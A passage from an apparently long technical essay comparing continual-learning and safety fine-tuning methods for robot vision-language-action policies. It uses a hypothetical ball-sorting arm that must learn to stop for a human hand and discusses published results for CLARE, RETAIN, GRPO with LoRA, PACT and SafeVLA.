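Keeping the old skill therefore depends on selecting the right subset of weights, and PackNet normally needs a task label to do this. Römer and colleagues gave none of the methods a task label, which probably explains much of PackNet's forgetting.

CLARE selects adapters automatically. For every task, it trains a small network in each chosen layer to compress and rebuild that task's features. When the robot is working, every network in a layer rebuilds the current features, and the layer uses the adapter linked to the network with the smallest error. If the sorting network has an error of 0.7 and the stopping network 0.2, the layer uses the stopping adapter.

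Without modification, CLARE would fail on a ball sorter whose original weights do the sorting, because it always activates one adapter per layer. If stopping is the first behaviour the owner adds, its adapter is the only one available and stays on even when the table is clear. The published results don't reveal this problem because they measure forgetting on tasks added after pretraining, each with its own adapters. The owner could fix it by training another rebuilding network on pictures of a clear table and linking it to an empty adapter. This requires pictures of old scenes, but no recorded movements.

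A harder problem is that the selector measures how familiar a scene is, not whether it is dangerous. On LIBERO, the instructions give the selector an easy cue even without a task label, but on the ball sorter it has only the picture. A gloved hand at the edge of the picture might change the features less than a lamp going out. The robot might then keep sorting near a hand, or stop because the room is dim.

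On the real arm, the policy chose adapters each time it computed a new chunk, and the robot carried out eight movements per chunk at 15 a second. If a hand arrived just after a choice, about half a second could pass before the policy chose again.

LifelongVLA, from He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence*, mixes two sets of added weights instead of choosing one. Apart from a constant scale factor,

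weights = original + (1 − α) × short-term + α × long-term

The short-term set learns the current task, while the long-term set learns more slowly from old examples and a frozen copy of the previous policy. A small network called a gate computes α, a number between 0 and 1, from the picture and the instruction. Because training includes both old and new examples, the gate could learn to distinguish them by whether a hand is present, even if the instruction doesn't change.

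This method still needs some old data, because it stores 50 samples from each task. It stores them as features extracted by the frozen part of the policy, rather than as camera images, and they take up about 100 MB per task. An owner without the original data would have to collect those samples from the working robot.

After ten LIBERO tasks, LifelongVLA averaged 83.2% success, compared with 70.2% for ordinary replay and 7.8% for sequential fine-tuning. Its success fell by an average of 11.4 points from each task's best earlier score, compared with 19.6 points for replay and 76.8 for fine-tuning. A version with only one set of added weights averaged 74.6% success and lost 21.8 points. That version also had half as many trainable weights, so the full version's advantage may come partly from extra capacity. On a real arm, LifelongVLA's success was above 80% on all five tasks.

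One task lost 36 points, which is not visible in the averages and would be a serious failure if that task were the stop. A gate that mixes the short-term and long-term sets can also stop the arm only partially. Suppose the short-term set changes w3 by −1, which stops the three-weight controller completely, and the long-term set changes nothing. If the gate gives α = 0.3 when a hand appears, the arm still carries the ball 30% of the way to its bin.

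A selector that reliably recognises a hand is a hand detector, so the owner could simply connect it to a safety layer. Separate weights are more useful when the response is too complicated for a simple rule, such as putting the ball down gently and moving aside.

### Averaging the old and new weights

RETAIN avoids the need for a selector by producing a single set of weights. Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, fine-tune a policy in the ordinary way and then average it with the original:

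final weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × fine-tuned weights

Here α is a fixed number that the owner chooses. At 0 the robot has its old policy, and at 1 it has the fine-tuned one. The averaging takes no further training and doesn't slow the robot down.

They tested RETAIN on a real arm with a version of Pi0, using 50 demonstrations of wiping a whiteboard and 100 of putting plates in a rack. Other fine-tuning methods scored 70–80% in familiar settings but only 30–50% on average with new objects, backgrounds or camera angles. In these new settings, RETAIN scored more than 60% on plates and close to 80% on the whiteboard. It also did as well as the original policy on the old tasks, but that test had only 44 attempts covering 17 instructions, so it could miss a modest decline.

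Mixing old data into the fine-tuning before averaging improved the results further in almost every test. When the two skills were added one after the other, RETAIN, with averaging after each round, also kept the plate skill much better than mixing in old data without averaging.

A lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, was less effective. It slowed the loss of old skills without preventing it, and the new skill worked less well in changed settings. An averaged policy also differs from a copy saved partway through fine-tuning, because the weights followed a curved path during training and the average was not on that path.

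### Half a stop

In the three-weight controller, that path is straight, and averaging does no better than the equal penalty. The old weights are (1, 0, 0) and the fine-tuned ones are (0.5, 0, −0.5). With α = 0.5, the average is (0.75, 0, −0.25), so the arm carries a red ball three quarters of the way to the bin on a clear table and halfway when a hand is present. With α = 0.8, the average is (0.6, 0, −0.4), the same weights that the equal penalty of strength 0.5 produced.

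Averaging can even weaken a stopping behaviour that training got right. Suppose the fine-tuned weights were (1, 0, −1), which make the arm both sort correctly and stop for a hand. Averaging them equally with the old weights would give (1, 0, −0.5). The arm would still sort perfectly, but it would move halfway to the bin when a hand was in reach.

A large network does not simply average the two behaviours. In simulation, success on the new task was near zero when the average was too close to the old policy, and highest at a point short of full fine-tuning. A complete stop might therefore still work at some α below 1. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the failures Yadav and colleagues describe are worrying. Their fine-tuned policies tended to do a task fully or not at all, whereas the averaged policies usually did at least part of it. Some averaged policies got stuck repeating attempts,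 and one arm picked up the eraser and dropped it on the whiteboard instead of wiping.

Those tests gave partial credit for partial success. An arm that wiped the board without erasing enough of the text scored 0.8 out of 1. But an arm that slows down by 80% when it meets a hand is still moving, so the owner should give no partial credit for a stop. Averaging is quick, so the owner can try several values of α with a dummy hand and reject any that don't stop the arm completely, however well the arm sorts. If only α = 1 passes, averaging doesn't help.

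### Choosing without the old data

The figures below come from different robots, tasks and measures, so they show how each method compares with its own baseline, not which method is best:

| Method | Old data needed | Extra memory | Old skills | New learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | Examples for measuring importances | Two numbers per weight, during training | Pi0 lost 61 points on varied objects, against 70 without protection | Unchanged for Pi0, 14 points lower for GR00T |
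| ConSFT | None | None | Pi0 fell from 49% to 34%, against 9% with plain fine-tuning | Same for Pi0 and Pi0.5, 7 points lower for GR00T |
| CLARE | None for added tasks; clear-table pictures for the ball sorter | About 2% per task | Lost 0 to 2 points in simulation, against 75 to 95 | 1 to 7 points below plain fine-tuning |
| LifelongVLA | 50 samples per task | About 100 MB per task, plus a copy of the old policy during training | Lost 11 points, against 77 | 96% on the last task, against 78% |
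| RETAIN | None, but better with some | One copy of the old weights, until averaging | Level with the original policy in 44 attempts | Better than plain fine-tuning in new settings, near zero if α is too low |

None of these experiments added a stopping behaviour that had to work while the instruction stayed the same. CLARE has the best retention figures, but its selector probably relies on a cue that the ball sorter would remove. RETAIN is the easiest to try because it needs only one ordinary fine-tuning run and a copy of the original weights.

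Besides replay, recordings of the arm sorting at a clear table can be used to train a "no adapter" choice for CLARE or to improve the fine-tuned policy before averaging. The owner should also save a copy of the original weights before safety training begins.

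## Reinforcement learning from the robot's own attempts

Penalties, frozen weights and averaging all limit how far training can move a policy from its old weights. An owner without the old recordings can also change where the new training examples come from. An operator's demonstrations may contain movements the old policy rarely made. In on-policy training, the policy learns from its own rollouts, so each update adjusts movements it already makes.

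In simulation, large robot policies have learned new tasks through reinforcement learning on their own attempts, with almost no forgetting and without using old data. But other studies of reinforcement learning found a lot of forgetting, and teaching an arm to stop raises a problem that doesn't arise in the benchmark tasks.

### One round of GRPO

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For a ball sorter learning to stop, one round would go like this:

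1. The arm makes a group of rollouts, say eight attempts at sorting while a simulated hand comes within reach. The policy draws its movements at random from those it considers likely, so the attempts differ.
2. A program gives each rollout a reward of 1 if the arm stopped for the hand and 0 if it didn't.
3. The program compares the rewards within the group: advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.
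4. Training makes the movements in rollouts with a positive advantage more likely, and those in rollouts with a negative advantage less likely.
5. The updated policy makes a fresh group of rollouts.

If two of the eight attempts end in a stop, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433. Each successful attempt then has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each failed one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

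GRPO also discourages large changes within a round. With the settings Hu and colleagues used, the incentive to make a good movement more likely disappears once its probability is 28% higher than it was at the start of the round. For a movement that starts with a probability of 10%, this happens at about 12.8%.

### A small correction to each layer

Hu and colleagues combined GRPO with LoRA, which writes the weights of a layer as

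W = W0 + BA

W0 is the layer's original table of weights, with d rows and k columns, and it stays fixed. Training changes only B, which has d rows and r columns, and A, which has r rows and k columns. r is called the rank. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 32, W0 has about 16.8 million weights, while B and A together have 262,144, or 1.6% as many. A low rank also restricts the possible changes. With r = 1, for example, every row of BA is a multiple of the same row.

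After training, the program can add BA to W0 and store the result as an ordinary layer. A merged LoRA doesn't prevent forgetting by itself, as the CLARE experiments showed.

### Eight methods on three LIBERO suites

Hu and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA with about seven billion weights, on five tasks from each of three LIBERO suites. The policy had 10,240 attempts at each task, or 5,120 in the suite of long tasks. Every method used GRPO and LoRA. The table gives average success after the last task, then NBT, both in percentage points:

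| Method | Varied layout | Varied object | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 81.2 / 0.3 | 93.2 / 1.0 | 89.8 / −2.4 |
| EWC | 66.1 / 0.7 | 82.6 / 0.1 | 86.6 / 0.8 |
| Replay of demonstrations | 80.2 / 0.6 | 88.8 / 4.5 | 88.8 / −0.2 |
| Replay that matches the old policy's outputs | 73.4 / 4.7 | 89.1 / 0.8 | 87.6 / 0.7 |
| Separate LoRA for each task | 79.6 / 0.0 | 92.4 / 0.0 | 88.4 / 0.0 |
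| Smaller steps in the vision-language part | 69.9 / −0.6 | 84.1 / −1.6 | 86.9 / −1.3 |
| RETAIN | 66.0 / 2.9 | 76.6 / 0.8 | 86.2 / 1.6 |
| All tasks together | 85.8 / – | 95.7 / – | 90.5 / – |

Plain sequential training caused very little forgetting and had the highest final success of the methods that learned the tasks in turn. The other sequential methods had little forgetting to prevent, and most of them learned new tasks more slowly. Training on all the tasks together did slightly better than plain sequential training. In the three settings where this gap was largest, Hu and colleagues closed it by doubling the number of attempts at the weakest task.

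During plain sequential training, success also rose by 3 to 6 points on five tasks per suite that the policy had not practised, so learning new skills did not reduce its general ability.

The result held when Hu and colleagues changed the camera position, the lighting, the robot's position or the order of the tasks. It also held for two other VLAs on different benchmarks, and for a sequence of 30 tasks. The test of Pi0 is the least informative of these because its success rose only from 19% to 30%, so it had little to forget. Each main experiment had three random seeds, and in the journal version they caution that they were looking for consistent trends rather than statistical significance. The whole study took the equivalent of about 3,600 days of computing on one A100 graphics processor.

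As in other LIBERO experiments, each task has its own instruction, whereas the ball sorter's stop has none. The tasks within a suite are also very similar. In the suite with varied objects, for instance, the arm always puts something in a basket, so practising with the butter may well help with the milk. The ball sorter doesn't get better at sorting by practising a stop.

### Taking the recipe apart

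On the suite with varied layouts, Hu and colleagues also removed one ingredient at a time:

| Training | Success before | Success after | NBT | Unpractised tasks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 56.9 | 81.2 | 0.3 | 57.1 |
| Demonstrations instead of reinforcement learning | 56.9 | 29.9 | 78.7 | 1.1 |
| All weights trained, without LoRA | 56.9 | 7.3 | 40.9 | 0.0 |
| Small policy with 12 million weights | 66.8 | 13.1 | 11.4 | 0.0 |

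All three changes ruined the policy. The small policy's near-total collapse barely shows in its NBT because NBT is measured from the success rate just after each task's own training, and most of the damage had happened by then. Success on a task had typically fallen by 63 points before its own training began, and that training brought the average success rate back up to only about 22%.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The small policy differed from the VLA in pretraining as well as size. The run without LoRA used the same step size as the run with LoRA, and that step size may have been too large for training seven billion weights at once.

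Hu and colleagues explain why they use both reinforcement learning and demonstrations. Reinforcement learning works with movements the policy already makes, so it can't suddenly make likely a movement the policy almost never makes. Demonstrations can, because training on them raises the probability of whatever the operator did.

Their reason for the large policy is geometric. Two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so an update for a new task is unlikely to disturb much old knowledge. To check this, they measured the overlap between new updates and weights that mattered for earlier training:

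overlap = sum of (importance × slope²) / sum of (slope²)

The slopes come from the new task, and the importances are the ones EWC uses, scaled so that the largest is 1. In the three-weight controller, the importances for sorting are 1, 0 and 0, and the first slopes from hand scenes are 1, 0 and 1, so the overlap is 1/2. The overlap was 0.02 for the VLA and 0.16 for the small policy, which fits their explanation. The comparison is rough because, with this scaling, one extremely important weight would shrink the overlap for the whole network. The measure also treats each weight separately, a simplification that may have made EWC less effective on VLAs.

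Hu and colleagues found that LoRA's low rank can't fully explain why it does less damage. When they raised the rank from 32 to 512, the changes had nearly as many independent directions per layer as those from full fine-tuning (about 303 against 325), yet NBT was still only 0.6. They point instead to how unevenly full fine-tuning changed the layers, with a few changing in very many directions. But full fine-tuning also changed the weights about ten times as much in total by their measure, so LoRA's smaller overall change could explain the result equally well.

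LoRA didn't slow learning here, perhaps because a success-or-failure reward carries little information. Each rollout provides roughly one bit, so the five tasks, with about 50,000 rollouts in total, provided roughly 50,000 bits. The LoRA matrices had about 100 million weights to store that information.

### Staying close to the old policy

The argument about on-policy training comes from *RL's Razor* by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025). They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and the robot policy OpenVLA on picking up a can in simulation. When both methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved old abilities much better than supervised training. The robot's old ability was opening and closing drawers.

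They explain this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

KL(P‖Q) = sum of P × log(P/Q)

It is large when P often does something that Q rarely does, so the order matters. Suppose the old ball sorter responds to a hand by carrying on 90% of the time, stopping 9% of the time and backing away 1% of the time. Stopping and backing away both count as safe. Training by reward, in its idealised form, makes both safe responses more likely and keeps their ratio at nine to one. An operator who always backs away would teach something quite different:

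| | Old policy | After rewards | After demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on | 90% | 1% | 1% |
| Stops | 9% | 89.1% | 0.1% |
| Backs away | 1% | 9.9% | 98.9% |
| KL(new‖old) | – | 2.22 | 4.49 |
| KL(old‖new) | – | 3.82 | 4.41 |

Both new policies are safe 99% of the time, but the one trained by reward is closer to the old policy, whichever direction the KL divergence is measured in. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, this kind of training ends at the policy with the smallest KL(new‖old) among all policies that always succeed.

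Their best predictor of forgetting was the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(old‖new), measured on the new task. In a small network that learned to tell even digits from odd ones, it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 93% for KL(new‖old) and at most 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. In the language models, KL(old‖new) accounted for 71%. Hu and colleagues cite this finding for "forward" KL, but the formula they print under that name is KL(new‖old), which Shenfeld and colleagues call reverse. The two usually rise together, so the slip does little harm to the argument, but anyone who measures the divergence should state the order.

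Forgetting seems to depend on the training examples rather than the algorithm. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the digit network's training labels to keep the divergence as small as possible, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the science task, training only on the model's own correct answers worked about as well as GRPO. The ball sorter's owner could similarly let the arm practise, train it only on the rollouts in which it stopped properly, and then collect new ones.

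The argument depends on having several good responses to choose from. If the only acceptable response is to stay put and keep hold of the ball, rewards and demonstrations both lead to it. Suppose the three-weight controller tries random movements around its usual output in hand scenes, and the reward is minus half the square of the movement. The average update then points in the same direction as in imitation, and the weights again end at (0.5, 0, −0.5), so the controller drops every ball halfway to the bin. A reward that accepts any safe response would leave the policy more freedom to stay close to its old behaviour, though it would still have to give up what it used to do 90% of the time.

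### Where reinforcement learning forgot

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that earlier tests were too easy, because the models had probably met similar material in pretraining. They trained a four-billion-weight model that answers questions about images on five recent sets of problems in turn, covering medicine, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts:

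| Training | Accuracy just after each task | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |

These averages include the last task. On the other four, the average drop was about 28 points for supervised training, 14 for GRPO and 18 for GSPO. So reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised training, but still far more than in Hu and colleagues' experiments. After GRPO, navigation accuracy ended at 15%, lower than before any training.

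GRPO has an optional penalty on KL(new‖old), which many people expect to limit forgetting. Luo and colleagues point out that it applies only to inputs from the new task, while forgetting happens on old ones. In their tests it consistently slowed learning and didn't reliably improve final accuracy. They prove that what limits forgetting is KL(old‖new) on the old task:

drop in average reward ≤ reward range × √(steps × average KL per step / 2)

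For example, if rewards are between 0 and 1 and the KL averages 0.0002 per step over 100 steps, success can't fall by more than 10 percentage points. Measuring the KL requires inputs from the old task, which the ball sorter's owner can get by clearing the table and switching on a camera.

The paper's own method identifies which weights changed most while the model learned each earlier task and penalises further changes to them, so it needs no old inputs. GSPO reached a final accuracy of 67.3% with this method and 55.9% without it. To protect sorting this way, the owner would need the weights from both before and after the arm learned to sort.

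*Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Lou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) identifies a further weakness. Rollouts with the same reward differed widely in how far they diverged from the previous policy, and these differences were strongly correlated with forgetting. GRPO gives the same advantage to all rollouts in a group that have the same reward, so it tends to reach solutions close to the previous policy but does not guarantee them.

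### Two more tests on robot policies

*CRL-VLA* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same VLA as Hu and colleagues but trained it with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO that learns to predict rewards instead of comparing a group of attempts. Its results for plain sequential training depended heavily on the choice of LIBERO tasks. BWT was +0.07 in one setting, meaning old tasks improved slightly, but −0.62 in another, where final success was zero.

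That zero includes the task the policy had just practised, so the training must have broken down altogether, which is worse than forgetting and not quite the same problem. Zeng and colleagues prevented this breakdown by storing old data, penalising KL(old‖new) on those data, and keeping a frozen copy of the old reward predictor. One version of their method reached 98% success in the setting where plain training had failed. A different version did best in the other setting, with 74%.

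*Towards Long-Lived Robots* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents LifeLong-RFT, which applies GRPO without moving the robot during training. For each picture in a set of demonstrations, the policy generates eight action chunks, and a program rewards each for its similarity to the operator's actions. The policy trains on its own action chunks, but without data on what would have happened if the robot had executed them. The method also replays five old demonstrations per task.

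The researchers first trained a policy on six tasks from each LIBERO suite, then added four more in turn, with ten demonstrations each. These are the NBT figures in percentage points, including a test with four tasks on a real arm:

| Tasks | Supervised training | LifeLong-RFT |
|---|---|---|
| Varied object | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| Varied layout | 14.0 | 3.7 |
| Varied goal | 25.2 | 3.1 |
| Long tasks | 17.3 | 12.8 |
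| Real arm | 18.3 | 6.1 |

This policy forgot little in most tests, even though training could change all its weights. It used replay and a step size one-twentieth of that in Hu and colleagues' experiments, so LoRA may be less essential than their comparison suggests. The method doesn't always help much, as the results on the long tasks show.

### A sorter that never stops

Hu and colleagues picked training tasks in which the policy already succeeded some of the time, because they wanted to refine existing abilities rather than teach new ones. A sorting robot that ignores hands has no such ability to refine. If all eight rollouts in a group fail to stop, every reward is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from them.

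Even a rare stop doesn't help much. With 10,240 attempts in groups of eight, there are 1,280 groups, and only those with both stops and failures teach the policy anything:

| Chance of a stop per attempt | Share of useful groups | Useful groups in 1,280 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 729 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 10 |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

An untrained sorter probably belongs near the bottom of this table, because a stop has to last for several action chunks in a row. If each chunk had a 10% chance of being motionless by luck, five in a row would happen once in 100,000 attempts.

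One remedy is a reward with intermediate values, so that slowing down scores higher than continuing at full speed. A safety cost can provide this, as can the reward in LifeLong-RFT. Part of the LifeLong-RFT reward is e^(−5 × distance), where distance is measured between the proposed and demonstrated movements on a normalised scale. If the demonstration shows the arm holding still, a proposal at a distance of 0.5 scores 0.08, one at 0.1 scores 0.61, and a complete stop scores 1. The policy can then improve gradually even if it has never stopped by chance, but this reward still requires demonstrations of stopping.

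### A few demonstrations, then practice in simulation

The other remedy is to teach the first stops by imitation. Hu and colleagues prepared their policies this way, and ten demonstrations gave a starting success rate of about 56% on two of the suites. For the ball sorter, a short round of training on stopping demonstrations, with some sorting data replayed, might raise the chance of a stop from nearly zero to 10% or more. Reinforcement learning could then take over. The imitation round should be short because training on demonstrations is the part of this plan most likely to damage the sorting.

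At a starting rate of 10%, the arm would move near the hand in thousands of attempts before it learned to stop reliably, so this practice should be done in a simulator. On a real arm, 10,240 attempts at 20 seconds each would also take 57 hours, not counting the time to put the balls back.

A simulator also records exactly where the hand is, which makes the reward easy to compute. The reward should require the arm to stay still while the hand is in reach and to put the ball in the proper bin after the hand has gone. If it required only stillness, an arm that never moved again would score as highly as one that waited and then sorted the ball. Some rollouts should have no hand and reward only correct sorting, so that the policy practises both behaviours.

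Simulated hands may look too clean, so the owner should vary their size, skin colour, sleeves and gloves, along with the lighting and camera position. Hu and colleagues leave transfer to physical robots for future work. The ball sorter will therefore need tests on the real table, with a dummy hand and the safety layer switched on, before anyone works beside it.

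## Training against a measured safety cost

A safety cost is a number that measures how badly a movement breaks a safety rule. Unlike a success-or-failure reward, it gives a sorter that never stops something to learn from. For the ball sorter, the cost could be the arm's speed as a share of its normal speed when a hand is within reach, and zero when the table is clear. Carrying on then costs 1, slowing to 30% costs 0.3, and stopping costs 0. (A drop also needs a cost of its own, or the arm could let go of the ball for free.)

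### The closest policy under a limit

In *PACT*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) aim to change the old policy no more than safety requires. They look for the policy with the smallest KL(new‖old), the measure of difference used above for on-policy training, among those whose average safety cost is at or below a limit.

The usual way to solve such a problem is to put a price λ on the cost and minimise

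KL(new‖old) + λ × average cost

At the minimum, moving a little probability from one movement to another can't lower the total. That is true only if log(new/old) + λ × cost is the same for every movement, which gives

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(−λ × cost)

The sign ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. Suppose that with a hand near, the old policy carries on with probability 0.90, slows down with probability 0.08 and stops with probability 0.02. At λ = 5, the three products are 0.90 × 0.0067 = 0.0061, 0.08 × 0.223 = 0.0179 and 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. Dividing each by their sum, 0.0439, gives the second row of this table:

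| λ | Carries on | Slows | Stops | Average cost | KL(new‖old) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 1.83 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 3.21 |
| 20 | under 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.003 | 3.84 |

A stricter limit needs a higher λ and moves the policy further from its old behaviour. Limiting the average cost to 0.1, for instance, needs a λ of about 7.65. When no hand is near, every cost is 0, so the formula multiplies every probability by 1 and leaves the sorting unchanged.

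The limit applies to an average, so the owner has to choose carefully what to average over. If a hand is near only 5% of the time, the untrained sorter's average cost over the whole day is 0.05 × 0.92 = 0.046, so a limit of 0.05 would require no change. The average should cover only the moments when a hand is near. Even then, a limit of 0.1 would allow the arm to stay at full speed in one of every ten such moments.

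The formula also can't create a movement that the old policy never makes, since zero times anything is zero. Rare movements are nearly as hard to produce. If the old policy stopped one time in a million and slowed down 8% of the time, λ = 10 would make it slow down 99% of the time and stop 0.02% of the time. Stopping would become more common than slowing down only at a λ of about 38. A few demonstrations of stopping before this training would therefore help.

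### What shared weights do to the formula

The formula treats each situation separately, but a real policy uses the same weights in all of them. In the three-weight controller, suppose the arm's movements vary around the controller's output with a standard deviation of 1, and the cost with a hand present is half the square of the movement. With a hand present, the formula then divides the average movement by 1 + λ. At λ = 5, the average movement for a red ball should be 1/6, or about 0.17, with a hand present and still 1 on a clear table.

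If the training includes both clear-table scenes and scenes with a hand, the weights settle at (1, 0, −0.83) and the controller meets both targets. If it includes only scenes with a hand, the weights settle at (0.58, 0, −0.42) and the arm drops every ball a little over halfway to the bin. As with replay, including the clear-table scenes preserves the sorting skill.

How far the arm moves also depends on the shape of the cost. With a squared cost, it still moves a sixth of the way when a hand is present, because the slope of the cost shrinks as the movement gets smaller. If the cost is instead proportional to the size of the movement, the slope is constant, and the most likely movement is exactly zero once λ reaches 1.

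### One round of PACT

PACT works on flow-matching policies and the closely related diffusion policies. It uses no demonstrations and no reward for completing the task, but it needs safety costs written as smooth functions of the movement. One of Wu and colleagues' costs, meant to prevent the gripper from poking an object, is the squared sideways distance between the object and the gripper's line of approach. If the object is 10 cm ahead and 3 cm to the side, the cost is 3² = 9, and it falls to 0 when the gripper lines up with the object.

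Each round of training goes like this:

1. The current policy makes a set of rollouts, 288 per round in most of the simulated experiments.
2. The program adds a little random noise to each recorded movement, and a frozen copy of the current policy estimates the clean movement.
3. The program computes the cost of that movement and the slope of the cost, which shows how to change the movement to make it safer.
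4. It corrects the frozen copy's output by a small multiple of the slope. In the poking example, the slope is 2 × 3 = 6, so a multiple of 0.05 shifts the gripper about 0.3 cm towards the line.
5. A "student" policy, which starts as another copy, trains to match the corrected output.
6. The student becomes the current policy, and the next round starts with fresh rollouts and a further share of λ.

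The frozen copy and the correction together act as a teacher. The robot could use this teacher directly only if it could compute the costs while working, which requires the exact positions of objects. A simulator supplies these during training. For the real robot, the researchers used an extra depth camera and vision programs, and they used a language model to select which costs applied at each stage. The trained student policy uses only the robot's usual cameras and runs as fast as the original policy. For the ball sorter, a tracker on a dummy hand could supply the costs during training, but the student could learn to react only to hands visible in its own cameras' images.

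PACT's main advantage over a success-or-failure reward is the slope of its cost. Even if the robot fails to stop in every rollout, the slope of a speed cost points towards slower movement in each one.

In PACT, however, the researchers choose the final value of λ by hand, and training doesn't use a cost limit. An owner who needs a particular average cost has to measure the result and, if it misses that target, try again with another λ.

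### Gains in success and safety

Wu and colleagues tested PACT on seven simulated two-armed tasks, such as picking up bottles, handing over an apple, pouring water and stacking blocks. They counted an attempt as safe if the robot never poked an object with the wrong part of the gripper, let one fall more than 5 cm, or tipped one over. The averages over the seven tasks were:

| Base policy | Success before | Success after | Safe before | Safe after |
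|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 45% | 73% | 41% | 65% |
| 3D Diffusion Policy | 27% | 43% | 32% | 41% |
| RDT-1B | 56% | 79% | 36% | 62% |
| Pi0.5 | 56% | 81% | 37% | 62% |

The researchers trained the first two policies from scratch for each task. They adapted two large pretrained policies, RDT-1B and Pi0.5, to the tasks and then trained them with PACT through LoRA. The weakest policy improved least, apparently because many of its failures came from missing skills rather than unsafe behaviour.

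Success and safety rose together on average, but they can differ widely on a single task. After PACT, Pi0.5 stacked the blocks in 92% of attempts but was safe in only 30%, so at least 62% of its attempts were successful but unsafe.

The tasks on a real two-armed robot were pouring from a capped bottle, pressing a nail into putty, moving an egg to a tray, and fitting a heat sink to a graphics card, with 25 trials each. The share of safe trials rose by 36.0 percentage points and average task progress by 36.8. Progress includes partial credit, for example a point for grasping the egg and another for lifting it, so it isn't a success rate.

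The paper's abstract gives average improvements of 30.7% in task success and 31.0% in safety violations. These figures fall between the simulation gains, which averaged 23 points in success and 21 in safety across the four policies, and the larger gains on the real robot. The paper doesn't explain how it combined the results, so the separate figures are more useful.

Fresh rollouts contributed a lot to the improvement in safety. On four of the tasks, Diffusion Policy was safe in an average of 36% of attempts before training and 71% after PACT. When the researchers used the same kind of teacher on a fixed set of rollouts from the original policy, with the same number of training steps, the safe rate reached only 43%. PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm, reached 42% when it trained on the same costs.

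PACT still worked well when the researchers simulated measurement error by adding noise of about 2 cm to the positions used to compute costs.

### Imposing the whole constraint at once

In theory, the final policy is the same whether λ rises gradually or all at once, because multiplying by exp(−2 × cost) five times equals multiplying by exp(−10 × cost) once. In the ball sorter's case, five rounds would lower the probability of carrying on from 90% to 66%, then 27%, 6%, 1% and 0.2%.

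When Wu and colleagues imposed the full constraint from the start, success at picking up two bottles and at handing over an apple eventually fell to nearly zero. Setting λ to five or ten times its best value had the same effect on most tasks. At a tenth of the best value, training was stable but safety improved very little.

They explain that a large correction requires movements the student has not yet learned to make well. Its next rollouts then reach unfamiliar situations, where the frozen copy is also a poor guide. The policy can drift into safe but useless behaviour, and without a task reward, nothing in the training brings it back. Small increases in λ keep each round's rollouts close to those of the last. Wu and colleagues prove that the KL divergence in one round can't exceed the increase in λ times the range of the cost, but the proof assumes a student that learns its target perfectly.

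The same comparison gives a reason for caution about training the robot only on its own successful and safe attempts, a method that worked well for Shenfeld and colleagues' language model. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the method worked well at first, but the success rate later fell sharply, especially for picking up two bottles. Wu and colleagues think keeping only selected attempts leaves too few examples, and unrepresentative ones. An owner who tries this on the ball sorter should test sorting after every round and keep the earlier copies of the model.

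### SafeVLA and a price that adjusts itself

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead look for the policy with the highest task reward among those whose average total cost per attempt stays under a limit. Only PPO's small steps keep the policy close to its old behaviour, so preserving the skill depends on the task reward.

Each training step combines two signals. One makes well-rewarded movements more likely, and the other makes costly ones less likely:

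total signal = (reward signal − λ × cost signal) / (1 + λ)

At λ = 4, the cost signal has four times the weight of the reward signal. After each round, the program adjusts λ:

new λ = old λ + step size × (average cost − limit)

For a simulated robot that had to find objects in a house, training on the task reward alone led to a cost of 11.6. The researchers set the limit at 20% of that, or 2.32. With their step size of 0.035, an average cost of 11.6 raises λ by 0.32 in one round. Once the cost has fallen to 2.0, λ drops by about 0.01 per round, and the task reward slowly regains influence on training.

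A fixed penalty is hard to choose. Suppose the ball sorter earns a reward of 1 for each sorted ball and loses λ for carrying on past a hand. If it waits for the hand to leave, it runs out of time in 40% of attempts, so its average reward is 0.6. Carrying on earns 1 − λ, so waiting earns more only if λ is above 0.4. At λ = 0.3, the arm would learn never to stop for a hand.

If the penalty λ is very high, the arm stops needlessly instead. When the picture is unclear and a hand is there with probability p, carrying on earns 1 − λp on average, and waiting earns more whenever p is above 0.4/λ. That threshold is 10% at λ = 4 but only 1% at λ = 40, where a shadow or a stray sleeve might be enough to halt the work. Better sensing improves this trade-off between safety cost and task success more than any choice of λ, and so does giving the arm enough time to finish after the hand has gone.

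### SafeVLA's results

The researchers trained a policy called SPOC, which had learned from demonstrations to control a wheeled robot with an arm. They used 150,000 simulated homes and counted five kinds of hazard, including collisions in tight corners, damage to fragile objects and contact with dangerous equipment. Each entry below gives the success rate, then the average cost per attempt:

| Task | Original policy | Task reward only | Fixed penalty | SafeVLA |
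|---|---|---|---|---|
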